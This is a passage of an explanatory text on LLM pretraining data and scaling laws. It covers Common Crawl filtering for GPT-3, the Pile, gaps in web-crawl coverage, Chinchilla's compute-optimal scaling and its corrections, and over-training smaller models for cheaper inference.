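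P(keep) = (2 − s)^−9

A page with a score of 1 was always kept. A page with a score of 0.9 had about a 42% chance of being kept, compared with under 3% at 0.5 and about 0.2% at 0. The randomness let in a few pages unlike anything in the reference collection. OpenAI also removed near copies with MinHash, which reduced the data by about a tenth.

It then added four smaller sources and decided how often the model would read from each:

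| Source | Stored tokens | Share of stored tokens | Sampling weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 410 billion | 82% | 60% |
| WebText2 (pages linked on Reddit) | 19 billion | 4% | 22% |
| Books, first collection | 12 billion | 2% | 8% |
| Books, second collection | 55 billion | 11% | 8% |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% |

The share of stored tokens depends on how much text the developer has collected. The sampling weight is the fraction of training tokens that comes from a source, and the developer can set it freely. Dividing the training tokens taken from a source by its size gives the average number of passes:

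passes = weight × D / stored tokens

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, 180 billion of them from Common Crawl. That was about 44% of the filtered Common Crawl text, which left more than 200 billion tokens unused. Wikipedia and the Reddit-linked pages were each used about three times, because OpenAI was willing to repeat text it considered better.

Common Crawl supplied 82% of the tokens in the collection assembled for GPT-3, but 60% of the tokens the model trained on, which still made it by far the largest source. People often confuse the two percentages. In 2023 Common Crawl's home page briefly credited the archive with "82% of raw tokens used to train GPT-3".

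### The Pile's 22 sources

OpenAI did not release its corpus. EleutherAI, a research group that began as a collective of volunteers, published an open alternative called the Pile at the end of 2020 (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2020). It contained 825 gibibytes of English text from 22 sources, including biomedical papers, computer code, court opinions, patents, film subtitles and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron.

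Common Crawl was again the largest source, but by a smaller margin. The Pile's version, Pile-CC, held 227 gibibytes, about 28% of the stored text, and EleutherAI gave it a sampling weight of 18%. A model trained with the recommended weights would make two passes over the biomedical papers and three over Wikipedia for every pass over Pile-CC.

The Pile was one developer's attempt to combine many sources, and publishing it led other developers to use the same data. Baack found that by late 2023, Pile-CC and C4 were popular filtered versions of Common Crawl, and most developers used a version someone else had filtered instead of making their own.

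EleutherAI also judged quality much as OpenAI had, training its classifier to prefer pages that resembled OpenWebText2, a collection of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Reddit's voters therefore influenced both corpora twice, first through the pages they had upvoted and again through the selection of similar pages from Common Crawl. Baack objects that most Reddit users are white and male, so their votes are a poor guide to what is worth reading in general. EleutherAI also chose the classifier's cut-off partly for convenience, adjusting it until Pile-CC was the size it wanted.

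### What the archive leaves out

Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that people often take the archive for the entire web, which is "absolutely not true". The crawler favors sites with many links to them, so it is less likely to include communities with few links. Because it runs on computers in the United States, a site that offers several languages may send it the English version. Facebook and *The New York Times* block it from most or all of their pages. Other publishers want to block it too, and *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* (Southern, 2026) reports that an American publishers' group sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter in June 2026.

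*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) measured the gaps in Common Crawl's coverage by comparing the domains in its July to September 2026 crawls with national registries. The crawls covered 13.4% of registered domains in Germany's .de zone, 18.3% in Hungary's, 22.7% in the Czech Republic's and 23.7% in Slovakia's. Domains without a working website explain only part of the shortfall. In a random sample of 10,000 Slovak domains, 7,787 responded to Lawenda's crawler and only 2,254 were on Common Crawl's list, so the crawls reached at most 29% of the working domains.

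The sites that do get in don't all have the same chance of returning. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, looked at how many of the domains in one crawl turn up again in another. The three researchers, who work for Common Crawl, fitted this formula to crawls from 2020 to 2025:

g(t) = κ + (1 − κ) c α^t

Here g is the share of domains that reappear t crawls later. A fraction κ of the domains the crawler tracks form a permanent core that it fetches every time. It fetches a fraction c of the others in each crawl, and a fraction α of them survive from one crawl to the next. As the gap grows, the second term approaches zero and the curve flattens at κ, which the researchers estimated at about 0.4. The core takes up more than 40% of any one crawl because the crawler misses some of the other domains. If it fetched three quarters of them, for example, the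 core would make up 47%. A developer who combines many snapshots therefore gets the core domains in every one, but each of the others in only some. The model is a simplification, and the researchers found signs that the domains outside the core are not all alike.

The crawler also doesn't go deepest into the sites that developers would value most. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026), also of Common Crawl, found almost no correlation (−0.08) across 5.7 million sites between how fully the crawler had covered a site and the share of its pages that passed a strict quality filter. He estimates that each crawl he examined missed tens of millions of good pages whose addresses the crawler already had. In simulations with a small budget, a crawler that sampled three pages per site and then went deeper into the best sites collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages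 per fetch as one that treated all sites equally. Ostendorff counts a page as good if a classifier gives it a high score, so the result concerns what developers currently select for rather than any deeper merit in the text.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compares the sources of a billion tokens from Common Crawl's September 2025 snapshot with the million most visited websites. The mix of languages and topics was similar, though the sample had less adult content and more German, even though 9.5% of the popular sites block Common Crawl's crawler. This is compatible with Lawenda's low figures, because popular sites are a small part of all registered domains. The archive seems to represent the most visited sites fairly well but to cover little of the rest of the web.

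Better filtering can correct some of this. A developer can keep a larger share of the pages in a neglected language or give them a higher sampling weight. But every step after the crawl either deletes text or changes how often a model trains on it, and as Paris and colleagues point out, no filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched. To get such pages, a developer has to run another crawl or find another source, as EleutherAI did for much of the Pile. Developers who filter the same snapshots differently will produce different corpora that all lack the same unfetched pages. For example, Common Crawl's crawler can't discover a page linked only from a Facebook post, so that page will be missing from every corpus made from the archive alone.

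## Chinchilla and the case for far more data (from 2022)

For two years after Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, developers increased the size of their models much faster than the amount of training text. The largest models passed 500 billion parameters, but most of them trained on about as much text as GPT-3. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, a sister company of Google, tested whether this was a good use of computing power. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they argued that developers should have used the same computing power to train much smaller models on several times more text.

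| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG 530B | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla is the model DeepMind trained to test the conclusion. Researchers now also use its name for the scaling law and the training recipe.

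### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The text came from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news and code. Most of these models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of those Kaplan and colleagues trained had fewer than 100 million.

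They also took more care with the learning rate, which determines how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers usually raise it briefly at the start and then lower it gradually, often following half a cosine wave. Much of the improvement comes late in this decline, so a run stopped partway through its schedule has a higher loss than one planned for that length. DeepMind's researchers found that a schedule more than 25% longer than the run clearly harmed the result, so they matched the schedule to the length of each run.

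The first method kept the model sizes fixed and varied the length of training. The researchers trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters four times each, with the longest schedule 16 times the length of the shortest. From these runs, they worked out the loss each model had reached after a given amount of compute. For each of 1,500 amounts of compute (C), they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size (N) and the number of tokens it had processed (D). Plotted on logarithmic axes, these points gave N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50.

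For the second method, the researchers chose nine fixed compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, giving each model just enough tokens to use up the budget. Plotting final loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve for each budget, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too little text. The researchers fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best model size. The nine lowest points gave N ∝ C^0.49 and D ∝ C^0.51. The same method gave 0.50 for both exponents on C4 alone, and 0.53 for parameters and 0.47 for tokens on computer code.

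For the third method, they fitted the formula from the first section, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the final losses of all these runs. A program adjusted the five constants until the predicted losses came as close as possible to the measured ones. It scored the misses with a function called the Huber loss, which keeps a few badly behaved runs from dominating the fit. The result was:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

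### Deriving the compute-optimal N and D

The formula gives the best split for any budget. Training costs C = 6ND operations, so a developer who chooses N has also chosen D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the law leaves a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A / N^α + B (6N / C)^β

As N grows, the second term shrinks and the third increases. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N equals zero. That condition simplifies to:

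αA / N^α = βB / D^β

At this point, making the model 1% larger would reduce the loss by as much as the matching 1% cut in tokens would raise it. Solving for N and D gives:

N_opt = G (C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G) (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The exponents a and b always add up to 1 because N times D must equal C/6. If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute, and the number of tokens per parameter never changes. If β is smaller than α, as in DeepMind's fit, the best ratio rises with the budget.

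| Estimate | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Parameters with 10× compute | Tokens with 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First method | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| Second method | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1× | 3.2× |
| Third method | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9× | 3.5× |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4× | 1.9× |

The third method reuses the runs from the other two, so the three are not fully independent. Still, their results differ from the 2020 result far more than from one another. The gap with the 2020 result grows quickly with scale. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the first method implies using about 32 times as much text, compared with 6.5 times under the 2020 rule.

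### Spending Gopher's budget on more text

Gopher, which DeepMind had presented in 2021, took about 5.76 × 10^23 operations to train. The first two methods put the best ratio at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so D = 20N and the budget becomes:

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

N is then the square root of 5.76 × 10^23 / 120, or about 69 billion parameters, and D is about 1.4 trillion tokens. The third method gave a smaller model of 40 billion parameters. DeepMind chose the upper end of this range and trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text.

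| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (harder reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, 64 examples given) | 28.2% | 35.5% |

Chinchilla also beat GPT-3, which scored 43.9% on MMLU, and outperformed the much larger MT-NLG 530B on most of the tests given to both. Chinchilla scored below Gopher on only four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and on four BIG-bench tasks. Its loss was lower than Gopher's on every part of the Pile that DeepMind tested. Hoffmann and colleagues gave this result less weight because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which made its training data more likely to include some of the test documents.

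The comparison changed more than data and size. For Chinchilla, DeepMind also used a better optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into parameter adjustments), kept more precise copies of the parameters during training, and slightly changed the tokenizer and the mix of sources. In experiments on smaller models, the changes to the optimizer and the precision lowered the loss on their own, so they probably account for some of Chinchilla's lead. A smaller experiment held more things equal. DeepMind used 10^21 operations to train each of two models, one near the size Kaplan and colleagues would have recommended, 4.74 billion parameters, and one near its own recommendation, 2.80 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

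Chinchilla also needed about a quarter of the compute Gopher did to produce each token, because that compute depends on the number of parameters. But training it required a great deal of text. DeepMind took 45% of the training tokens from MassiveWeb, its main collection of web pages, and this single compute-optimal run used up the collection, going through it 1.24 times on average. It went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. Another 10% of the tokens came from C4, a corpus that many other developers also used.

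### Why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for all their models, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Hoffmann's team showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split between parameters and tokens.

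Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 experiment and then corrected its suspected faults one by one. They analyzed over 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, testing each setup on two web datasets, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb. Before the corrections, their exponents for parameters were 0.86 and 0.84. Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88, then reduced it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the number of tokens the model processes in each training step.

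| Experimental setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with no decline | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model converts its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this step out of their compute figures. That hardly matters for a large model, but in their smallest models this step accounted for about 90% of the compute.

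The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. In the 2020 setup it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, at least as long as the best training run for small models. These models had to process extra text to get past the warm-up, so the apparent best number of tokens was too high at small budgets and seemed to grow very slowly as budgets increased. Batches of about 500,000 tokens also hurt small models by leaving them only a few hundred training steps.

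Matching the learning rate's decline to each run changed the exponent by only about 0.03. In the last row, the exponent reaches Chinchilla's 0.50 even though the learning rate never declines after the warm-up. DeepMind's explanation was therefore mostly wrong, although a well-matched decline does lower the loss itself.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, concentrated on how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the table that turns tokens into numbers, known as the embedding table, and DeepMind had included it. From the dimensions of DeepMind's models, Pearce and Song estimated the total number of parameters as:

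N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

N is the number of parameters outside the table. The table adds nearly 5 million parameters when N is 1 million, and about 54 million, or less than 4%, when N is 1.5 billion. Leaving the table out of the count therefore makes small models look much smaller than they are but barely affects the count for large ones, so the best model size appears to rise more steeply with compute.

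To measure the effect, Pearce and Song used DeepMind's fitted law to simulate training runs for 20 models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range, then analyzed the runs without counting the table's parameters. The exponent was 0.74 with DeepMind's published constants and 0.78 with a later correction, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, all with fewer than 5 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the table.

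Pearce and Song thus attribute much of the gap to counting, while Porian and colleagues find that it is only one of several causes. They disagree partly because they set out to explain different numbers. Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected 0.88, which also reflects poorly tuned training. Pearce and Song's simulation started from DeepMind's well-tuned runs, so it could not reproduce the effects of poor tuning. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer but restored the long warm-up and the incomplete compute count, they got 0.72, which is also close to the corrected 0.73.

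Both studies support DeepMind's exponent and attribute the 2020 result to problems that are worst in small models. Developers had extended a trend measured largely on small models to GPT-3 and its successors, which is a large part of why those models were trained on so little text for their size.

### Errors in the third method

DeepMind's own results contained an inconsistency. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, but the constants from the third method recommend about three times that ratio at the same budget. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to find out why. The researchers, from the institute Epoch AI, did not have DeepMind's raw data, so they recovered it from a published graph. The position of each dot gave a model's size and compute, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01. They then fitted the same formula to 240 of these runs:

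| | DeepMind's fit, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues' fit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| Parameter exponent, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best size for Gopher's budget | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Best number of tokens | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 18 |

The last three rows come from putting each set of constants into the formulas for N_opt and D_opt. The refitted law agrees with the first two methods and with the model DeepMind built.

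Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes for the poor fit. First, DeepMind's researchers averaged the errors over all the runs when they should have added them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best constants. One of DeepMind's lead researchers confirmed this. Second, the published paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because D is so large, the rounding raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

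The early stop also made the estimates look far too certain. DeepMind had reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the parameter exponent, a. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require around 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate was 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02.

With the corrected data exponent, doubling the number of training tokens removes 22% of the data term, rather than 18%. The correction also changes E, the irreducible loss, by 0.12. The refitted law puts Chinchilla's entire reducible loss at only about 0.16, so estimates of how much improvement remains depend heavily on the fit.

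The refitted law also shows more clearly what went wrong with Gopher. Its predicted loss is 2.00, of which 0.05 comes from limited size and 0.13 from limited text. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, with about 0.08 from each. A model that balanced size and text well could have reached Gopher's predicted loss with roughly half the compute, even though the two predicted losses differ by only 0.03.

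The refit is still somewhat uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with very high losses, all of which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Including those runs raises the data exponent to 0.45 and the best ratio to about 26 tokens per parameter. The formula seems to work badly for models trained on extremely little text.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another discrepancy in DeepMind's paper. Its reported parameter counts for 50 models differ from those a standard formula gives for the models' listed dimensions, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. The team refitted the scaling law with the reported counts, the standard ones, and a third set from a formula that reproduces nearly all the reported figures. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter in each case.

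Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to see what would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same number raised or lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but the ratio stayed constant across compute budgets. Subtracting a fixed number from every count made the best ratio fall as compute grew. Leaving out the embedding table is roughly this kind of error, and it pushed Kaplan and colleagues' result in the same direction. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's recipe. Their tests support this for counting errors, but the tests reanalyze DeepMind's experiments, so they can't show that 20 is the right ratio for other text or model designs.

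### Why 20 is not a constant

The ratio of 20 comes from a particular set of models, texts and training settings. Even DeepMind's three methods agree on it only at small scale. These are the ratios implied by the projections in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, which predate the correction of the third method:

| Parameters | First method | Second method | Third method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
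| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |
| 10 trillion | 22 | 29 | 143 |

The first two methods give exponents for tokens of 0.50 and 0.51. That small difference makes their estimates for a model with 10 trillion parameters differ by 76 trillion tokens.

Other experiments have found lower ratios. In their best-tuned setup, Porian and colleagues measured 14 to 16 tokens per parameter on RefinedWeb and 11 to 22 on OpenWebText2. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study of data selection, found 10 to 12. It covers more than 500 models with up to 6.6 billion parameters, trained on 11 differently filtered datasets. The ratio showed no clear trend as compute increased and was similar for every filtering method.

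A lower ratio reduces the demand for text by less than one might expect. If r is the number of tokens per parameter, the best number of tokens for a budget C is:

D = √(rC / 6)

With a fixed compute budget, halving the number of tokens per parameter cuts the training text by only about 29%, because the developer uses the saved compute for a larger model that also trains on a lot of text. At 11 tokens per parameter, Gopher's compute budget would be enough to train a model of about 93 billion parameters on 1.0 trillion tokens, more than three times as many tokens as Gopher used.

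Researchers disagree about whether better text lowers the ratio of tokens to parameters. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it does, though according to Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepSeek still found that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly similar rates. On OpenWebText2, which DeepSeek considered better than its main dataset, it got an exponent of 0.578 for parameters, while Porian and colleagues got 0.518. They suspect that DeepSeek trained its models on some of the text more than once, since the dataset has only about 30 billion tokens.

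The data-selection study also gives little support to DeepSeek's explanation. Its best filter let a model reach the same benchmark results with less than a quarter of the compute that unfiltered text required, yet the best ratio hardly changed. Another 2024 study, of the MiniCPM model family, found ratios well above 20 and attributed them to improvements in model design, but Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements and saw no such increase. The measured ratios vary between laboratories, but nobody has shown how much of the variation comes from the text and how much from how each team trains its models.

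The demand for data also depends on the quality of the text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* ranks the documents in a web corpus by their similarity to benchmark questions, then compares models trained on different shares of the ranking. With about 10^20 operations, keeping only the top 3% of the tokens worked best. The best share was about 10% at 10^22 operations, and 30% at 10^23 according to the fitted curves. In a second corpus it rose more slowly, to about 10% at 10^23. Larger budgets thus favored both more tokens and looser filtering, even before the models had to repeat any text. Developers who follow this pattern would keep more of the same web pages for larger models, including many that they would reject for a smaller one.

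### Beyond the measured range

The largest budget in DeepMind's second method was 3 × 10^21 operations. Chinchilla used about 190 times as much, and its success is good evidence that the law holds up to that scale, though Hoffmann and colleagues note that they had only two comparable runs that large. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than 12,000 times the second method's largest budget. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes more than 15 trillion training tokens as typical for commercial models, at least 30 times as many as in DeepMind's longest experimental run.

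DeepMind's researchers had already seen signs that a straight line might not hold over such distances. When they fitted separate lines to the small, middle and large budgets, the slopes differed, with the best model size growing more slowly at the top of the range. If this continues, the best models for large budgets would be even smaller and trained on even more text. The researchers assumed a power law and left the question to later work.

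The formula itself may be part of the problem. Because it adds a term for parameters to a term for data, it implies that extra text helps small and large models by the same amount. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this on two sets of experiments with more than 500 combinations of model size and data. They found larger models gained more from extra text. The usual formula worked well in the middle of the range but was wrong by several percent for models trained on very many or very few tokens for their size. By comparison, the refitted law predicts losses for Gopher and Chinchilla that differ by only 1.3%.

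The Meta researchers proposed a law with one more constant, k:

L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is DeepMind's formula. With any other value, the benefit of more text depends on the size of the model, as it did in Kaplan and colleagues' joint law. The equations for the best N and D stay the same, because the split that minimizes the sum in brackets also minimizes any positive power of it. But the fitted constants change, so the recommended ratio does too. Videau and colleagues report that the gap between the two laws' recommendations grows with compute, reaching a factor of 100 at the budgets of the largest current models.

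That figure is a long extrapolation. In the Meta researchers' own experiments, the new law reduced the average error on the largest test runs from 5.2% to 0.7%, but those runs used only about 10^22 operations. On the other set of experiments, the error barely changed, from 2.5% to 2.3%. The new law fits the measured range better, but it has not been tested at the scale where the two laws disagree most.

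Even if DeepMind's formula is right, its constants are quite uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that for training runs of 10^26 operations or more, the data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10^26 operations, a ratio of 4 means training a model of 2 trillion parameters on about 8 trillion tokens, while a ratio of 40 means training one of about 650 billion parameters on 26 trillion tokens.

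The choice of ratio affects the amount of text much more than the loss, because the loss curves DeepMind found are fairly flat near their minimum. Under the refitted law, the best ratio at this budget is about 16 tokens per parameter. If that is correct, a developer who used 4 would need about 19% more compute to reach the same loss, and one who used 40 would need about 8% more. Training a smaller model on extra text therefore takes little extra compute, and many developers now choose to do so because a smaller model costs less to run.

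## Training beyond the compute-optimal amount (from 2023)

A compute-optimal model takes the least compute to train for the loss it reaches, but its developer also needs compute to run it. Training happens once, while a popular model may process billions of tokens a day for as long as people use it. The compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Since 2023, many developers have therefore trained smaller models on far more text than is compute-optimal. Researchers call this over-training, although the model's loss keeps falling. A larger model would have reached a lower loss with the same training compute.

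### Adding the cost of running the model

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, put both costs into one calculation. Training takes about 6N operations per token, but running the model takes only about 2N. If the model will read and write D_inf tokens over its lifetime, the total is:

C_total = 6ND + 2N × D_inf

DeepMind had fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues fixed the loss and looked for the lowest total compute. Using DeepMind's formula for the loss, the best N and D satisfy:

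αA / N^α = (βB / D^β) × (1 + D_inf / 3D)

If nobody uses the model, D_inf is zero and the equation is the compute-optimal condition from the previous section. As use grows, the factor in brackets rises above 1, so the best model has more error from limited size and less from limited text, which means it is smaller and trains for longer. The equation has no general algebraic solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically.

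In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters can reach the same loss if it trains on about twice as much text:

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 577 billion | 1.24 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 44 | 177 |
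| Operations for training | 4.5 × 10^22 | 5.2 × 10^22 |
| Operations for running | 5.2 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Total | 9.7 × 10^22 | 8.0 × 10^22 |

The smaller model takes about 16% more compute to train but needs 12 billion fewer operations for each token it processes. It breaks even after processing about 600 billion tokens, and after 2 trillion it has saved 17% of the total compute. These figures use DeepMind's original constants, which overstate the optimal number of training tokens. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, the larger model needs about 260 billion training tokens and the smaller one about 580 billion, and the saving rises to 28%.

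Counting operations also understates the saving in money. A model writes its answers one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip idle. Sardana and colleagues assumed that generating text uses 1% of a chip's capacity, compared with 50% for training. They then considered a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens. The developer would minimize compute by training 41.6 billion parameters on 7.9 trillion tokens, but would minimize cost by training 21.5 billion parameters on 27 trillion tokens, more than three times as much text. At the hardware prices of the time, minimizing cost would reduce the total from $51.5 million to $23.8 million.

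The calculation assumes that a developer can forecast demand before training and find enough text. It also assumes that two models with the same loss are equally useful.

Developers have a further reason to prefer small models if the model can attempt a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts for the compute of one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model. If p is 20% for the smaller model, at least one of its ten attempts will be right 89% of the time. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the number of attempts to the scaling law and fitted it to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. The best number of tokens per parameter rose far above 20. To check this, they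 heavily over-trained some models, which did better than compute-optimal ones given the same compute for answering. The method counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so it suits tasks where a program can pick out the right answer, such as code with tests.

### How small a model can be

A developer can't keep shrinking a model and making up for it with text. The scaling law gives a rough idea of the limit. Suppose α and β are both 0.36, close to the corrected values. Half of a compute-optimal model's reducible loss then comes from limited size and half from limited text. A model with a fraction s of the parameters reaches the same loss with t times the tokens if:

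s^−α + t^−α = 2

| Size relative to the compute-optimal model | Tokens needed | Training compute | Tokens per parameter, if the optimum is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 times | 1.3 times | 100 |
| 40% | 4.0 times | 1.6 times | 200 |
| 30% | 8.8 times | 2.6 times | 590 |
| 25% | 18 times | 4.5 times | 1,400 |

Halving the model's size adds little to the compute needed for training. Cutting it to a quarter takes 18 times as much text, and below about 15% of the original size no amount of text is enough, because the error from limited size alone exceeds the target. These figures assume that the formula still works at several hundred or more tokens per parameter, although DeepMind fitted it almost entirely to runs with fewer than about 100.

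### Testing the laws on over-trained models

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested whether small experiments could predict the loss of over-trained models. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web corpora: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. The number of tokens per parameter, which they call M, ranged from 5 to 640. Assuming that α and β are equal, they rewrote DeepMind's law in terms of compute and M:

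L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) C^−η

Here η is half of α, and M affects only the factor in brackets. On a log-log graph of reducible loss against compute, models with different ratios should therefore fall on parallel lines, with more over-trained models on higher lines. The measurements showed this pattern.

Gadre and colleagues then fitted the law to five small models, four trained on 20 tokens per parameter and one on 320. From these they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute to train as the five small models combined. The prediction was within 0.7% of the measured loss. That margin is about half the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

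They also predicted the model's average error rate on 17 tasks to within 3.6% of its value. Predictions for single tasks were much less accurate. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the predicted error on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, was off by 26% to 82% depending on the training corpus. Models trained on only 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the trend.

Sardana and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but tested larger models only up to 1,000. Loss kept falling throughout, though more slowly than a fit to ordinary runs would suggest. DeepMind's formula gave an irreducible loss of 0.17 when they fitted it only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, and 1.45 when they included all 47 models. An estimate that is too low makes extra text look more useful than it is. None of their fits matched the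 longest runs of the smallest model, so the token requirements in the table above are probably too low at the extreme end.

In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) explain why fits to a narrow range of tokens-per-parameter ratios go wrong. If every run has the same ratio, D is a fixed multiple of N. When α and β are also nearly equal, the terms for size and text have almost the same shape, so the fit can't separate their contributions to the loss. In experiments with models of 5 million to 77 million parameters, laws fitted to varied ratios predicted new data better than laws fitted to fixed ratios in 97.3% of comparisons. This suggests that the single over-trained model in Gadre and colleagues' fit was essential to their prediction.

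Later work broadly supports their result, and over-training is predictable enough for planning. *InfoLaw* (2026) again found nearly parallel curves. It used constants fitted to less over-trained models to predict runs that included a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 640 billion tokens, about 530 per parameter. Videau and colleagues tested predictions on the longest runs at each model size, which they had held out from two sets of experiments. The average errors were 2.0% and 1.4% with DeepMind's formula, and 0.9% and 0.6% with their own law, in which the benefit of text depends on model size.

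### Disclosed token counts

Over-training grew quickly in Meta's Llama models. According to Sardana and colleagues, Meta trained LLaMA 7B on 1 trillion tokens, Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion. Within about a year of LLaMA's release in 2023, tokens per parameter for a small model rose from about 140 to almost 1,900. Meta said it trained the first LLaMA models this way because small models are cheaper to run.

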